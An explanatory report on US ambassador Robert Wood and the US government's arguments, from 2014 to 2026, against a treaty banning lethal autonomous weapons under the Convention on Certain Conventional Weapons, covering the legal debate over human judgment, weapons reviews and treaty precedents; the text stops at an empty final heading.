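# Robert Wood and US opposition to a treaty banning autonomous weapons

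## Who Robert Wood is and how the Geneva weapons talks work

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments began informal talks about them in Geneva in 2014 and formal talks in 2017. A growing number called for a treaty to ban the weapons before armies used them widely, but the United States opposed it. Robert Wood was a US ambassador in Geneva from 2014 to 2021, as these positions took shape, although other officials delivered most of the American statements about these weapons.

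Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018) counted 22 states in favor of a ban after the November 2017 meetings. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups that has sought a treaty since 2013. The count therefore comes from an interested party, but the campaign had people taking notes at the meetings. The US delegation said there that it did not support any agreement at that time, whether legally binding or only political. In 2019 Namibia became the thirtieth state to ask for a ban, according to the campaign's *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019).

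### Wood's post

The Senate confirmed Wood as US representative to the Conference on Disarmament on July 15, 2014. He served from that August until October 2021, under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The official biography from the U.S. Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament also lists him as special representative on biological weapons and US commissioner on the joint commission for New START, the nuclear arms treaty with Russia. He was a career diplomat who had been in the Foreign Service since 1988 and had often worked as a spokesman, including at the US mission to the United Nations in New York and, for the first six months of the Obama administration, as acting State Department spokesman. He also ran press relations at the embassy in Berlin. He returned to New York in October 2022 as alternate US representative for special political affairs at the United Nations and served until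 January 20, 2025. Fox News' *Robert Wood*, a short profile, gives the same years for his disarmament post and this one.

Wood's title in Geneva referred to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body of 65 member states that, with its predecessors, produced the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The talks on autonomous weapons took place separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties hold their own meetings with their own chairs and budget. The two sets of meetings have little connection beyond both being held in Geneva. The U.S. Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament listed its work as covering the Conference, biological weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, support for arms talks with Russia, and the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which meets in New York each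 October. It did not list the CCW. Wood's best-documented remarks on autonomous weapons come from the First Committee.

### How the CCW makes rules

The CCW dates from 1980. The convention itself is a framework, and its prohibitions are in five protocols that states accept individually. The protocols cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The convention had 125 parties by October 2017, according to an Indian delegate quoted in the United Nations' verbatim record, *First Committee, 17th meeting* (2017). The United States had joined all five protocols. The parties, which the treaty calls High Contracting Parties, meet every year and hold a Review Conference roughly every five years to set the longer-term program.

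The Campaign wanted a sixth protocol to the CCW. Adopting one would take a series of decisions, and any party could block each of them because the CCW works by consensus.

France proposed the subject in 2013, and the parties agreed to informal meetings of experts, which could not commit them to anything. These took place in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. The 2016 meeting agreed on recommendations, and the Review Conference of 12 to 16 December 2016 (United Nations, *Fifth Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2016) set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE. Any state may attend a GGE, and the participants speak for governments. Human Rights Watch (2016) had told the delegates that a formal group was the only credible outcome, and that the CCW was otherwise "in a holding pattern" while the weapons came closer to use. Earlier groups of this kind had led to protocols,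 so campaigners had some reason to care about the change of status.

The process is slow. The GGE should have met in April 2017, but the meeting was postponed to August and then cancelled because parties had not paid their dues. Brazil owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010. After Brazil paid, the group met from November 13 to 17, with 86 countries taking part. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador, chaired the meeting, and the group adopted a report by consensus on the final evening. A week later, the annual meeting of the parties gave the group ten more days of talks in 2018.

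None of this meant that drafting had begun. The parties would first need to agree on a negotiating mandate, a formal decision to start writing an agreement. They would then have to agree on the text, and after that each state would decide for itself whether to join.

A single government can stop the process at any of those points except the last. The United States therefore had a veto, but so did every other party, and some opposed a ban at least as firmly. Russia told the First Committee in October 2017 that the GGE should work without "attempts to impose preventive limitations or prohibitions", according to extracts in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach at the UN in New York*. Israel also opposed a ban. If the United States had changed its position, it would have removed one obstacle among several. Under the same rule, the GGE exists only because no party, including the United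 States, objected to it in 2016.

### What a ban would mean

Diplomats use "legally binding instrument" to mean a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join it. In 2017, France and Germany instead proposed a political declaration followed by a code of conduct, which would have recorded shared commitments without creating legal duties. A preemptive ban is one that states agree on before a weapon is in general use. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent, and campaigners cite it as proof that such a ban is possible.

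The parties had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, which are harder to describe than lasers that blind people. According to Wareham, Norway told the GGE in November 2017 that it had in mind a system able to "search for, identify, and engage targets using lethal force without human intervention". The Campaign described the weapons as lacking "meaningful human control", which it wants a treaty to require for every use of force. The United Kingdom told the First Committee that such weapons "do not and may never exist", and that any system meeting the British definition would break existing law. Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected to confining the talks to future technology and wanted to look at any emerging weapon with some degree of autonomy.

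Much of the later argument depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. A ban based on the British definition would take nothing away from any country's armed forces, while one based on a broad definition might cover missile defenses that navies already use. Two governments could both say they oppose killer robots and still disagree about every actual weapon, so the number of states for and against a ban is a rough measure of what they would sign.

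### What Wood said

Two speeches that touch on autonomous weapons are certainly Wood's, and he gave both to the First Committee. He gave the earlier one, *69th UNGA First Committee Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (Wood, 2014), on October 22, 2014, ten weeks into his job. One paragraph of this long address covers autonomous weapons. In it, Wood welcomed the expert meeting held that May and said the talks should continue within the CCW. He said it was "still too early to determine where these discussions might or should lead". He also said that further expert work on autonomy, and on how states review new weapons before fielding them, "could support a framework" through which states might deal with their concerns.

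Here Wood declined to commit without rejecting a treaty, and "framework" could mean a treaty, a list of good practices or very little. He did not express hostility to arms treaties in general. In the same speech, he urged other states to consider signing the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the international sale of weapons. He also described a new US policy on anti-personnel mines, which brought American practice outside the Korean Peninsula into line with the main requirements of the Ottawa Convention, which bans such mines.

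Three years later, on October 18, 2017, Wood mentioned autonomous weapons only in passing. According to the United Nations record, he was "deeply disappointed" that a shortage of funds had cut the GGE's meeting from ten days to five, and he asked the parties to pay their share on time. He said nothing for or against a treaty. Within a month, the American delegation in Geneva told the GGE that it was "too early" to support a prohibition.

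Beyond those two speeches, little on the subject can be attributed to Wood. He briefed journalists about the First Committee in New York on November 2, 2017 and in Geneva on October 4, 2018. The notices, from the U.S. State Department (2017) and in UN Geneva's *Press Conference at the request of the Permanent Mission* (2018), give the committee's work as the topic and do not mention autonomous weapons. The United States was among the countries that raised autonomous weapons at the General Assembly in 2019. It was not among the 37 that did so at the First Committee a year later, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *75th UN Assembly* (2020), but such lists don't identify who spoke for each country.

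It is also hard to tell who spoke for the United States at the CCW's own meetings. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016), a speaker list from the disarmament project of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, identifies the American only as "Mr.", as does its *Statements from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2018). Either entry could refer to Wood or any of several colleagues. There are no known public remarks by Wood on autonomous weapons since he left government.

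### Who spoke for the United States

In the first years, Michael Meier, a State Department lawyer, spoke for the United States at CCW meetings. Three weeks after Wood's speech in New York, Meier (2014) set out the US position in Geneva in *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*. He said it was his tenth year in the CCW and that he had taken part in its negotiations on cluster munitions and on mines other than anti-personnel mines. He knew the forum far better than Wood, who had been in Geneva for three months. Meier (2015) spoke for the delegation again on April 13, 2015, in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*. Joshua Dorosin, another State Department official, spoke for it at later meetings.

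Many of the American texts name no speaker. An index of statements from 2014 to 2016, on the page of the U.S. Delegation's *Remarks at UNGA Thematic Discussion on Other Weapons of Mass Destruction*, credits several on autonomous weapons only to the delegation. One covers ethics, another weapons reviews, and another "appropriate levels of human judgment", the more flexible standard from Pentagon policy that Washington preferred to meaningful human control. Wood's name appears in the same index, on a speech about chemical and biological terrorism. Through 2020, the delegation continued to put "Ambassador Robert Wood" on his speeches to the Conference on Disarmament but no name on the GGE statements.

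Wood probably did not deliver most of the unsigned American statements, but a missing name does not prove this, because other lists omit his name from speeches he did give. For example, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots printed part of his October 2017 speech under only the heading "United States", and the UN's verbatim record is needed to identify him as the speaker. Without a record that names him, an unsigned statement can safely be attributed only to the delegation.

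Even the speeches under Wood's name are government texts. Wood said it was "still too early to determine where these discussions might or should lead", and Meier later told the CCW parties that it was "premature to decide where these discussions might or should ultimately lead". The wording is so similar that both were almost certainly reading out language that officials in Washington had already settled.

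The Arms Trade Treaty offers a better test, because US policy on it changed while Wood was ambassador. In 2014, under Obama, he asked other countries to consider signing it, but he did not do so in his October 2017 speech, under Trump. The United States had backed a resolution welcoming the treaty in 2016 but abstained in autumn 2017, and Wood explained the vote, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals Shift at UN First Committee*. He may have changed his mind about the arms trade, but the change of president is the simpler explanation.

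An ambassador's statement is good evidence of the government's policy at the time, but weak evidence of the ambassador's own opinion of it. Diplomats also advise their governments and comment on drafts, and sometimes they persuade their governments to change position. Wood may have influenced the US position on autonomous weapons, but his two speeches don't show whether he tried to.

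## The argument that existing law is enough

The United States argued against a treaty mainly on the grounds that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that it was too early to negotiate anything new. The delegation developed the legal argument in a statement of April 2015 and four working papers between 2017 and 2019. None of these texts names an individual author or speaker.

Supporters of this argument say that the law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL), binds people whatever weapon they use, so its rules on attacks already cover anyone who uses an autonomous weapon. They add that governments review new weapons before fielding them, which catches designs that nobody could use lawfully, and that commanders stay responsible for what they launch. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) called IHL a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating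 all weapons.

Many other governments accept the first step of this argument. In an addendum to its report, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) recorded that many delegations thought only humans can comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), but that they disagreed about whether existing law was sufficient. A rule can apply to a weapon and still be too general to restrain its use, and most of the dispute is about whether existing law is too general in this way.

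### The rules on attacks

Three rules matter most, and the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) took its definitions of them from the Pentagon's law of war manual. Distinction means that combatants may attack military objectives but may not direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires combatants to take feasible steps to reduce the risk to civilians when planning and conducting attacks.

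The US interprets these as duties of combatants, not of machines. Armies have used homing missiles for many years, and the law has never required the missile to work out whether its target is lawful; that is the job of the person who fires it.

In the US view, the difficulty of the legal analysis depends on what the person using the weapon knows. If an operator sees an enemy missile battery and fires a missile that homes in on its radar, the analysis is almost the same as for an unguided weapon. It is harder when a commander switches on a system, such as one that automatically shoots down incoming rockets, before knowing of any specific target. The United States compared this to laying anti-tank mines, which can be lawful even though nobody knows which tank will set one off. The commander must still intend to hit only military objectives, have evidence that the system is reliable, and judge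 that the risk to civilians is not excessive.

### An illustration: a munition that hunts radars

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy's mobile air-defense radars with a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead. It can circle an area for two hours, compare the radar signals it detects with a library of enemy signals, and dive at any radar that matches. The same area contains an airport whose radar guides civilian planes.

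The legal work starts before the army owns the weapon. Engineers test how often the munition mistakes a civilian radar for a military one, and lawyers ask whether anyone could use it lawfully. A munition that made this mistake in 2 percent of tests would probably still pass, because an army could use it over open sea or empty desert, though the lawyers might forbid its use near airports.

Most of the duties fall on the commander, just before launch. To respect distinction, the commander must aim only at military radars and have good reason to trust the munition to tell them from civilian ones in this place. A low error rate on a test range is weak evidence if the airport has bought a radar similar to the army's. To respect proportionality, the commander must estimate the civilian harm, including harm to people near each likely target and to planes in the air if the airport loses its radar,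 and weigh it against the value of destroying the air defenses. Feasible precautions might include programming a no-strike zone around the airport, shortening the flight, or keeping a radio link so that an operator can call off the attack.

If the enemy parks a radar beside a hospital after launch, an operator who can see this over the link must reconsider and, if the expected harm has become excessive, stop the attack. Without a link, the last human judgment may have been made two hours earlier, about a target nobody had seen. One view in the group's 2019 discussions was that human judgment is meaningful only if it comes close in time to the attack. The US papers include no such requirement.

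The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) cited an established radar-homing weapon, the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile, which senses a category of target and guides itself to it. It also suggested programming weapons to look for signals not generally found among civilian objects. This method works well unless a civilian signal, such as an airport's radar, resembles a military one.

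### Weapons reviews and Directive 3000.09

The *U.S. Delegation Statement on Overarching Issues* (2015) explains that a review rules out a weapon if its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, if it is inherently indiscriminate, or if it belongs to a class that the law already prohibits. "Inherently indiscriminate" is a narrow category. The United States said in 2017 that reviewers ask whether anyone could use the weapon in line with distinction and proportionality under any circumstances, and particularly in the way the military plans to use it. Most other questions about targeting can be answered only when the facts of an operation are known. Reviews can therefore stop the worst designs, but they leave much of the protection of civilians to commanders.

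Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to review new weapons. The United States is not a party, but it calls reviews a "best practice" and conducts them under Pentagon policy, which requires a lawyer to examine every weapon the department intends to acquire. For the United States, this part of the argument therefore rests on a policy that it can change without asking other countries.

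Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012, adds further rules on autonomy in weapons. Senior officials must examine certain weapons that use autonomy in new ways, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Directive also requires realistic testing, training for operators, and controls that operators can readily understand. In 2015 Meier told the CCW meeting that the Directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

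The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* replaced the 2012 version on January 25, 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense, and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon system. The new version kept the requirement that people who authorize, direct or operate autonomous weapons follow the law of war.

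The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary that a rushed rewrite could weaken testing and human judgment and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on September 3, and there was no public report of a new version by early December. The 2023 text is therefore probably still in force, although the Pentagon could have replaced it without publicity.

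### Human judgment or human control

The Directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States explained in its August 2018 paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon, the setting and the task, and sometimes less is better. Its examples were the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defense systems, which can automatically hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner can.

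Supporters of a ban want a treaty to require "meaningful human control" instead. The United States objected that countries understand the phrase differently, and that control of a weapon differs from judgment about using force. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike a computer recommends has control but exercises almost no judgment. Taking control away from people can also help them achieve what they intend. For example, the US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

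The button example is a good argument against requiring only some form of control. It's a weaker argument against requiring *meaningful* control, since supporters of that standard could also say that reflexive approval fails it. The US objection that the phrase is vague applies to "appropriate" too. For example, neither term limits how long a munition may circle before someone must look again.

The two standards do differ in what they rule out. A treaty requiring meaningful control for every use of force would set a minimum, however imprecise, that a government could fail to meet. Under the Directive, the government using the weapon decides how much judgment is appropriate, and it may decide on very little. The sentence about judgment is also a design requirement, which means that a weapon has to allow people to exercise judgment. Other provisions, on training and on following the law of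 war, have to ensure that people actually exercise it.

### The claim that autonomy protects civilians

The United States did not only argue that a ban was unnecessary. In the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper from April of that year, it argued that these technologies could save civilian lives. It listed five benefits:

- Munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves once they are no longer useful. Anti-aircraft guns already fire rounds that self-destruct, so that shots that miss do less damage when they fall.
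- AI can search hours of surveillance video and make commanders more aware of civilians near a target.
- Software can estimate the likely damage from a strike in minutes, where it once took hours or days.
- Automated targeting can make weapons more accurate. The paper's historical case was the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of US sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it.
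- Robots and automatic defenses can give soldiers under fire more time before they shoot back. Robots can scout ahead of a patrol, and the Boomerang system uses microphones to locate the source of gunfire in less than a second.

If these benefits are real, a ban could lead to more deaths. An army that could not use a precise autonomous weapon might use artillery or a minefield instead. In 2019, the United States suggested that a system able to target enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than either. The 2018 paper ended by urging states to encourage such innovation rather than "stigmatize or ban" it.

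But most of the examples do not support that conclusion. Video analysis, damage estimates and gunfire detectors give information to people, who then decide what to attack. The Thanh Hoa example shows the value of precision, but it is about how many bombs it took to destroy a bridge, not how many civilians died. A treaty limited to weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention could allow all of these.

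Other examples in the paper are more like the weapons in dispute. They include the CBU-105, which releases submunitions that use sensors to find and attack armored vehicles, and a land-based version of the Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. A broad ban might cover them and put civilians at greater risk, though a treaty could exempt defensive systems.

The benefits also depend on how armies behave. In its 2017 paper, the United States said that the existence of "smart" weapons does not necessarily require states to use them instead of "dumb" ones. An army might also use a more precise weapon to attack targets it would otherwise have left alone. The 2017 paper presented this as an advantage, because commanders could attack where a cruder weapon would kill too many civilians. But because armies might attack more targets, greater precision per strike does not guarantee fewer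 civilian deaths overall.

### Can a machine judge proportionality?

Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that fully autonomous weapons would have trouble with distinction and even more with proportionality, which requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage. People make that judgment during an operation as well as when planning it, because circumstances change. A computer may be able to estimate how many people are near a target, but it is much harder to program it to decide what destroying the target is worth.

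The United States argues that existing law is enough because it requires the commander to judge proportionality and forbids using the weapon if the commander expects excessive harm. This argument is convincing for a system that shoots down rockets over a warship, because the commander can foresee nearly everything it might hit. It becomes less convincing as the weapon covers a larger area for a longer time, because the commander has to judge attacks whose circumstances are still unknown.

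In March 2019, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that promotes respect for the law of war, warned that combatants could lose the ability to make the judgments that international humanitarian law requires in each context. It said this raised the question of whether new rules were needed.

The US papers imply some limits. The United States wrote in 2019 that it would not seem reasonable to strike immediately on a computer's assessment if the system often misidentified civilian objects, the context contradicted the assessment and the strike was not urgent. By the same reasoning, a commander who cannot predict what a munition will do over a city should not launch it there. But each government decides for itself when a weapon is predictable enough. A treaty could limit the area, duration or type of target, which would be easier to check than a commander's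 expectations.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose the munition in the illustration destroys the airport's radar because a programmer mislabeled a signal. The commander relied on good test results, the programmer made an honest error, and the manufacturer delivered what the army ordered. Critics fear that none of them would be held responsible.

The United States denied in 2018 that there was an accountability gap. It said that machines are not "intervening moral agents" and that people remain responsible for their decisions to use force. In its 2017 paper, it had said that states are responsible for what their armed forces do with autonomous weapons, and that domestic law can cover wrongdoing by developers and testers. In 2019 it said that automatic logs could make investigations easier.

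These are good answers where someone has acted wrongly, but in the airport case nobody may have broken the law of war. The 2017 paper said that mere accidents and equipment malfunctions do not violate that law, even when they kill civilians, and that commanders must be judged on the information they had at the time.

The same is true when an ordinary missile fails, so autonomy does not create the problem, but it could make such cases more common if commanders rely on software they cannot inspect. The United States acknowledged in 2018 that current AI systems were often opaque to their operators and that this posed "trust and accountability issues". It proposed to address this through research into systems that produce explanations of their outputs. A treaty could instead prohibit the use of the most opaque systems, or require states to compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault.

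### Secret reviews and unrestricted development

Critics also say that few states conduct weapons reviews and fewer publish them. It is hard to establish how many do, because a government can review a weapon without telling anyone. The United States responded by describing its own process and encouraging other states to share their practices, but outsiders still could not check the results. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reported that no weapon had yet gone through the Directive's senior-level review, because the United States was not then developing lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's ordinary legal reviews had a longer history, but this special safeguard for autonomy was untested when the delegation was recommending it in Geneva. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon would not say whether any weapon had been through the senior-level review, according to DefenseScoop's *After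 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Even a perfect review system would leave governments free to develop most autonomous weapons, because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution regulate attacks, not the development or possession of weapons. The United States did not dispute this. In 2015 its delegation said that a weapon is lawful unless the law prohibits it, and no specific rule prohibited autonomy. The United States also regarded continued development as desirable, for the reasons in the humanitarian-benefits paper. Existing law is therefore not enough for anyone who wants to stop these weapons before armies have them, as the CCW parties did with blinding lasers.

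### The moral objection

Some opponents of autonomous weapons think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, even if it never makes a mistake. They often invoke the Martens Clause, which has been in law-of-war treaties since 1899. Under the clause, people remain protected by the "laws of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. In 2018 Human Rights Watch wrote that governments' major concerns about fully autonomous weapons included the clause and moral shortcomings. The ICRC also made an ethical argument for human control that year, in a paper whose summary appeared in Arms Control Today's *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018).

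The US delegation answered in 2015 that the Martens Clause is relevant but does not itself prohibit any weapon. It asked other countries to separate what is illegal from what is "morally undesirable". It also said that armed conflict does violence to human dignity whatever the weapon. In an August 2018 paper, the delegation went further and argued that if a technology protects civilians better, using it is likely to be more ethical than refraining.

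The delegation had good grounds for saying that the clause does not amount to a ban. But people who want a new treaty don't need to show that the weapons are already illegal, and moral objections are a common reason for changing the law. The argument that autonomous weapons could save civilian lives does not fully answer the moral objection either. Someone who thinks a machine should never select a person to kill may accept that these weapons would kill fewer people by mistake and still want to prohibit them. The disagreement is then about ethics, and interpreting existing law cannot resolve it.

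### The US and ICRC positions in 2026

The American legal position has changed little. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the Biden administration said that international humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework" for autonomous weapons. It also wanted states to spell out how the law applies to these weapons, and had proposed draft articles for this purpose with several other countries. This was a small concession to the critics, because in 2018 the United States had opposed codifying best practices or setting new international standards for human-machine interaction.

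The Trump administration repeated the main argument in a working paper of November 4, 2026. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the administration called a binding treaty unnecessary and said nobody had established that autonomous weapons were inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious. The administration again argued that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians, and it proposed further work on a nonbinding instrument. The government has taken a similar view of its suppliers. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described a Pentagon policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, so the law would set the limits instead of the companies' own restrictions.

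The ICRC does not think existing law is enough. In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a combination of bans and restrictions, short of a blanket ban (Associated Press, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, 2026). They described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as a "moral red line". US policy in 2015 was fairly close to this. Pentagon rules let human-supervised autonomous weapons, without higher-level approval, defend crewed bases and vehicles against certain attacks but not select humans as targets. Senior officials could waive that limit, which they could not do with a treaty prohibition.

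## The argument that a treaty is premature

The United States also argued that it was too soon for a treaty on autonomous weapons. This differs from its legal argument that existing law is adequate, which implies that governments will never need a treaty. Calling a treaty premature allows that they may need one later, so the United States should be able to say what it is waiting for.

American statements often combined the two claims. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a September statement with no named speaker, the US delegation said it had "not been persuaded that a new treaty is necessary" because IHL already provided a framework. It then warned against codifying conclusions that new technology would make obsolete. Only the second point is about timing, so a government that believed the first would still oppose a treaty after the technology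 had matured.

### How the wording changed

American officials were using the word "premature" before Wood reached Geneva. Stephen Townley of the State Department led an eight-person delegation to the first expert meeting, in May 2014. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate* reported that US officials at the time considered talk of a ban, or of any other specific measure, premature. An unnamed official wrote in an email on May 21 that it was "premature to consider where the discussions may be leading". Wood and Meier both said much the same that autumn.

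Taken literally, this position was neutral, because if it is too early to know where talks will lead, it is too early either to start a treaty or to rule one out. The United States also did not object in principle to binding CCW rules. In the same November 2014 speech, Meier said his government had long supported a legally binding protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines and still preferred that outcome.

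By the GGE's first meeting in November 2017, the delegation was using the phrase while also refusing to negotiate. *Too Early for a Ban* (Evans, 2018) identifies the American speakers as Charles Trumbull, a State Department lawyer, and Dorosin. Trumbull said in the opening statement that it "remains premature" to consider where the talks should lead and that the United States did not yet support negotiations. Dorosin added that even a code of conduct was premature while states lacked a shared understanding of the basic issues. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that in April 2018 the United States was one of five countries that explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law, along with France, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom. In March 2023 an unnamed State Department spokesperson said that it was "not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument".

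The refusal may have been US policy all along. In 2014 the talks were informal and only five states had submitted statements calling for a ban, so nobody was close to asking the United States to negotiate. By late 2017, 22 states had done so, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 states, wanted negotiations to begin.

### What would make the time right

None of these officials named a date or condition for ending the delay, though the State Department (2023) came closest. It said that states had "basic disagreements" about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve, so a negotiation would probably fail. It wanted the GGE to first clarify how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, starting from a proposal that the United States had made with five allies in 2022. The department called this "the very work that would be necessary to responsibly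 develop a legally binding instrument" and urged supporters of a treaty to back it as an intermediate step, but did not promise to negotiate once the work was done.

By September 2026 they had done some of it. The GGE's final report included a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons and affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, thought this was enough to start negotiations. It also said that Russia and the United States had weakened the text, which lost its references to predictability and reliability. Two months later the United States proposed five more years of work toward a nonbinding instrument. Progress on the stated obstacles had not brought it closer to negotiating. This does not prove that the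 2023 position was insincere, because a characterization is less than a definition and a different administration was in office.

The condition was also a poor fit for a forum that works by consensus. The United States was waiting for states to agree on what the weapons were and why they were a problem, so any state that wanted no treaty could keep the condition from being met by continuing to disagree.

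### The missing definition

In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) told the April 2016 expert meeting that some delegations seemed to mean machines that could learn by themselves when they spoke of autonomous weapons, while others used the term broadly enough to include existing weapons. The term does allow very different definitions. If an autonomous weapon is anything that fires without a human decision, landmines qualify. At the other extreme, Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* described a Chinese proposal that covered only indiscriminate systems with no human oversight and no means of shutting them down.

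The United States was not consistent about the term either. Meier said in 2016 that homing munitions and defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis were not lethal autonomous weapons. A paper the United States submitted to the GGE on November 10, 2017, called homing missiles "relatively rudimentary autonomous weapons". *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a second US paper of the same date, quoted Pentagon definitions that class some homing munitions as only semi-autonomous. Under the same definitions, a system that selects and engages targets is autonomous even if a person supervises and can override it. That appears to include Patriot in its automatic mode.

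Yet the United States said in the second paper that the GGE didn't need a definition, and that drafting one to specify which weapons to ban would be "premature and counterproductive". It preferred a list of general characteristics. In the US argument, states were not ready to negotiate because they disagreed about what the weapons were, and they should not settle that question in a definition because they had not decided to negotiate.

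The same paper explained that lawyers usually write a definition for a particular rule, as the CCW's drafters did for remotely delivered mines. This supports the critics because it suggests that negotiators would settle the definition while deciding what to restrict. *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017), a campaigner's report from the November meeting, argued that delegates could start with weapons that select and engage targets without human control and refine the wording later. The Pentagon had used a similar definition to regulate its own weapons since 2012, although the United States cautioned that the GGE might need a definition for other purposes.

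### Changing technology

The United States also said that it was too early to judge what the technology would do. In its 2017 paper on the characteristics of autonomous weapons, it warned against "hasty judgments", because people often change their views of a technology as they gain experience with it. The defense analyst Paul Scharre asked in *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) whether delegating targeting decisions to machines would save lives or cause more accidents, and said that constant change in the technology made this hard to answer. He added that autonomous weapons were already possible for simple missions.

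A treaty can survive such changes if it regulates what people must decide, not how the machine works. For example, a rule that a person must approve every attack on a human target would apply to the software of both 2017 and 2026. The American paper similarly recommended describing the weapons by how people use them, without reference to types of machine reasoning.

A treaty written this way could still be broad enough to prohibit useful weapons. According to Wareham, the experts on the technology panel in November 2017 generally seemed to agree that a ban would not interfere with other uses of the technology. This is more reassuring for makers of civilian AI than for a navy that depends on automatic defenses. The navy would need an exemption in the text, which would require negotiations.

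### Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

Campaigners replied that governments had banned other weapons despite similar objections. The closest case is the CCW's 1995 preemptive ban on blinding lasers, which the United States later joined. Speaking for Human Rights Watch in 2015, Goose said in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* that the initial opposition to the laser ban had been much stronger than any yet seen to a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

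The laser protocol shows that states, including the United States, can prohibit a weapon without long experience of it in war and without giving up the underlying technology. It bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but armies still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

But the drafters could identify a blinding laser by the injury it was built to cause, whereas autonomy is a function of many missiles, guns and air defenses, some of which armies have relied on for decades. A drone might need an operator's approval for each strike one day and attack without it the next, after a software change, so outsiders would struggle to check compliance. Armies also lost little by renouncing blinding lasers and would lose much more under a broad ban on autonomy. The precedent is therefore more useful for a narrow rule, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target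 people, than for a ban on autonomy in general.

Goose also recalled that "military lawyers and others" had said existing law was sufficient and that bans on antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions were unnecessary and unachievable. He did not attribute this view to US officials. States adopted the two treaties anyway, in 1997 and 2008. These cases are good evidence that governments may want new rules even when lawyers are satisfied with the old ones, but weaker evidence about when to adopt them, because both weapons had injured civilians for decades before the bans. Supporters also negotiated both treaties outside the CCW, and the United States joined neither. Some European countries have since withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of Russian threats, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

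The cluster-munitions treaty offers one answer to the fear that a treaty would ban useful weapons. In its 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, the United States noted that the cluster-munitions treaty recognizes the value of submunitions designed to detect and engage a single target. The treaty's drafters distinguished between weapons partly by what their sensors could do.

Countries had not agreed on a comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons eleven years after Goose said he expected one "in a matter of a few years".

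### The cost of waiting

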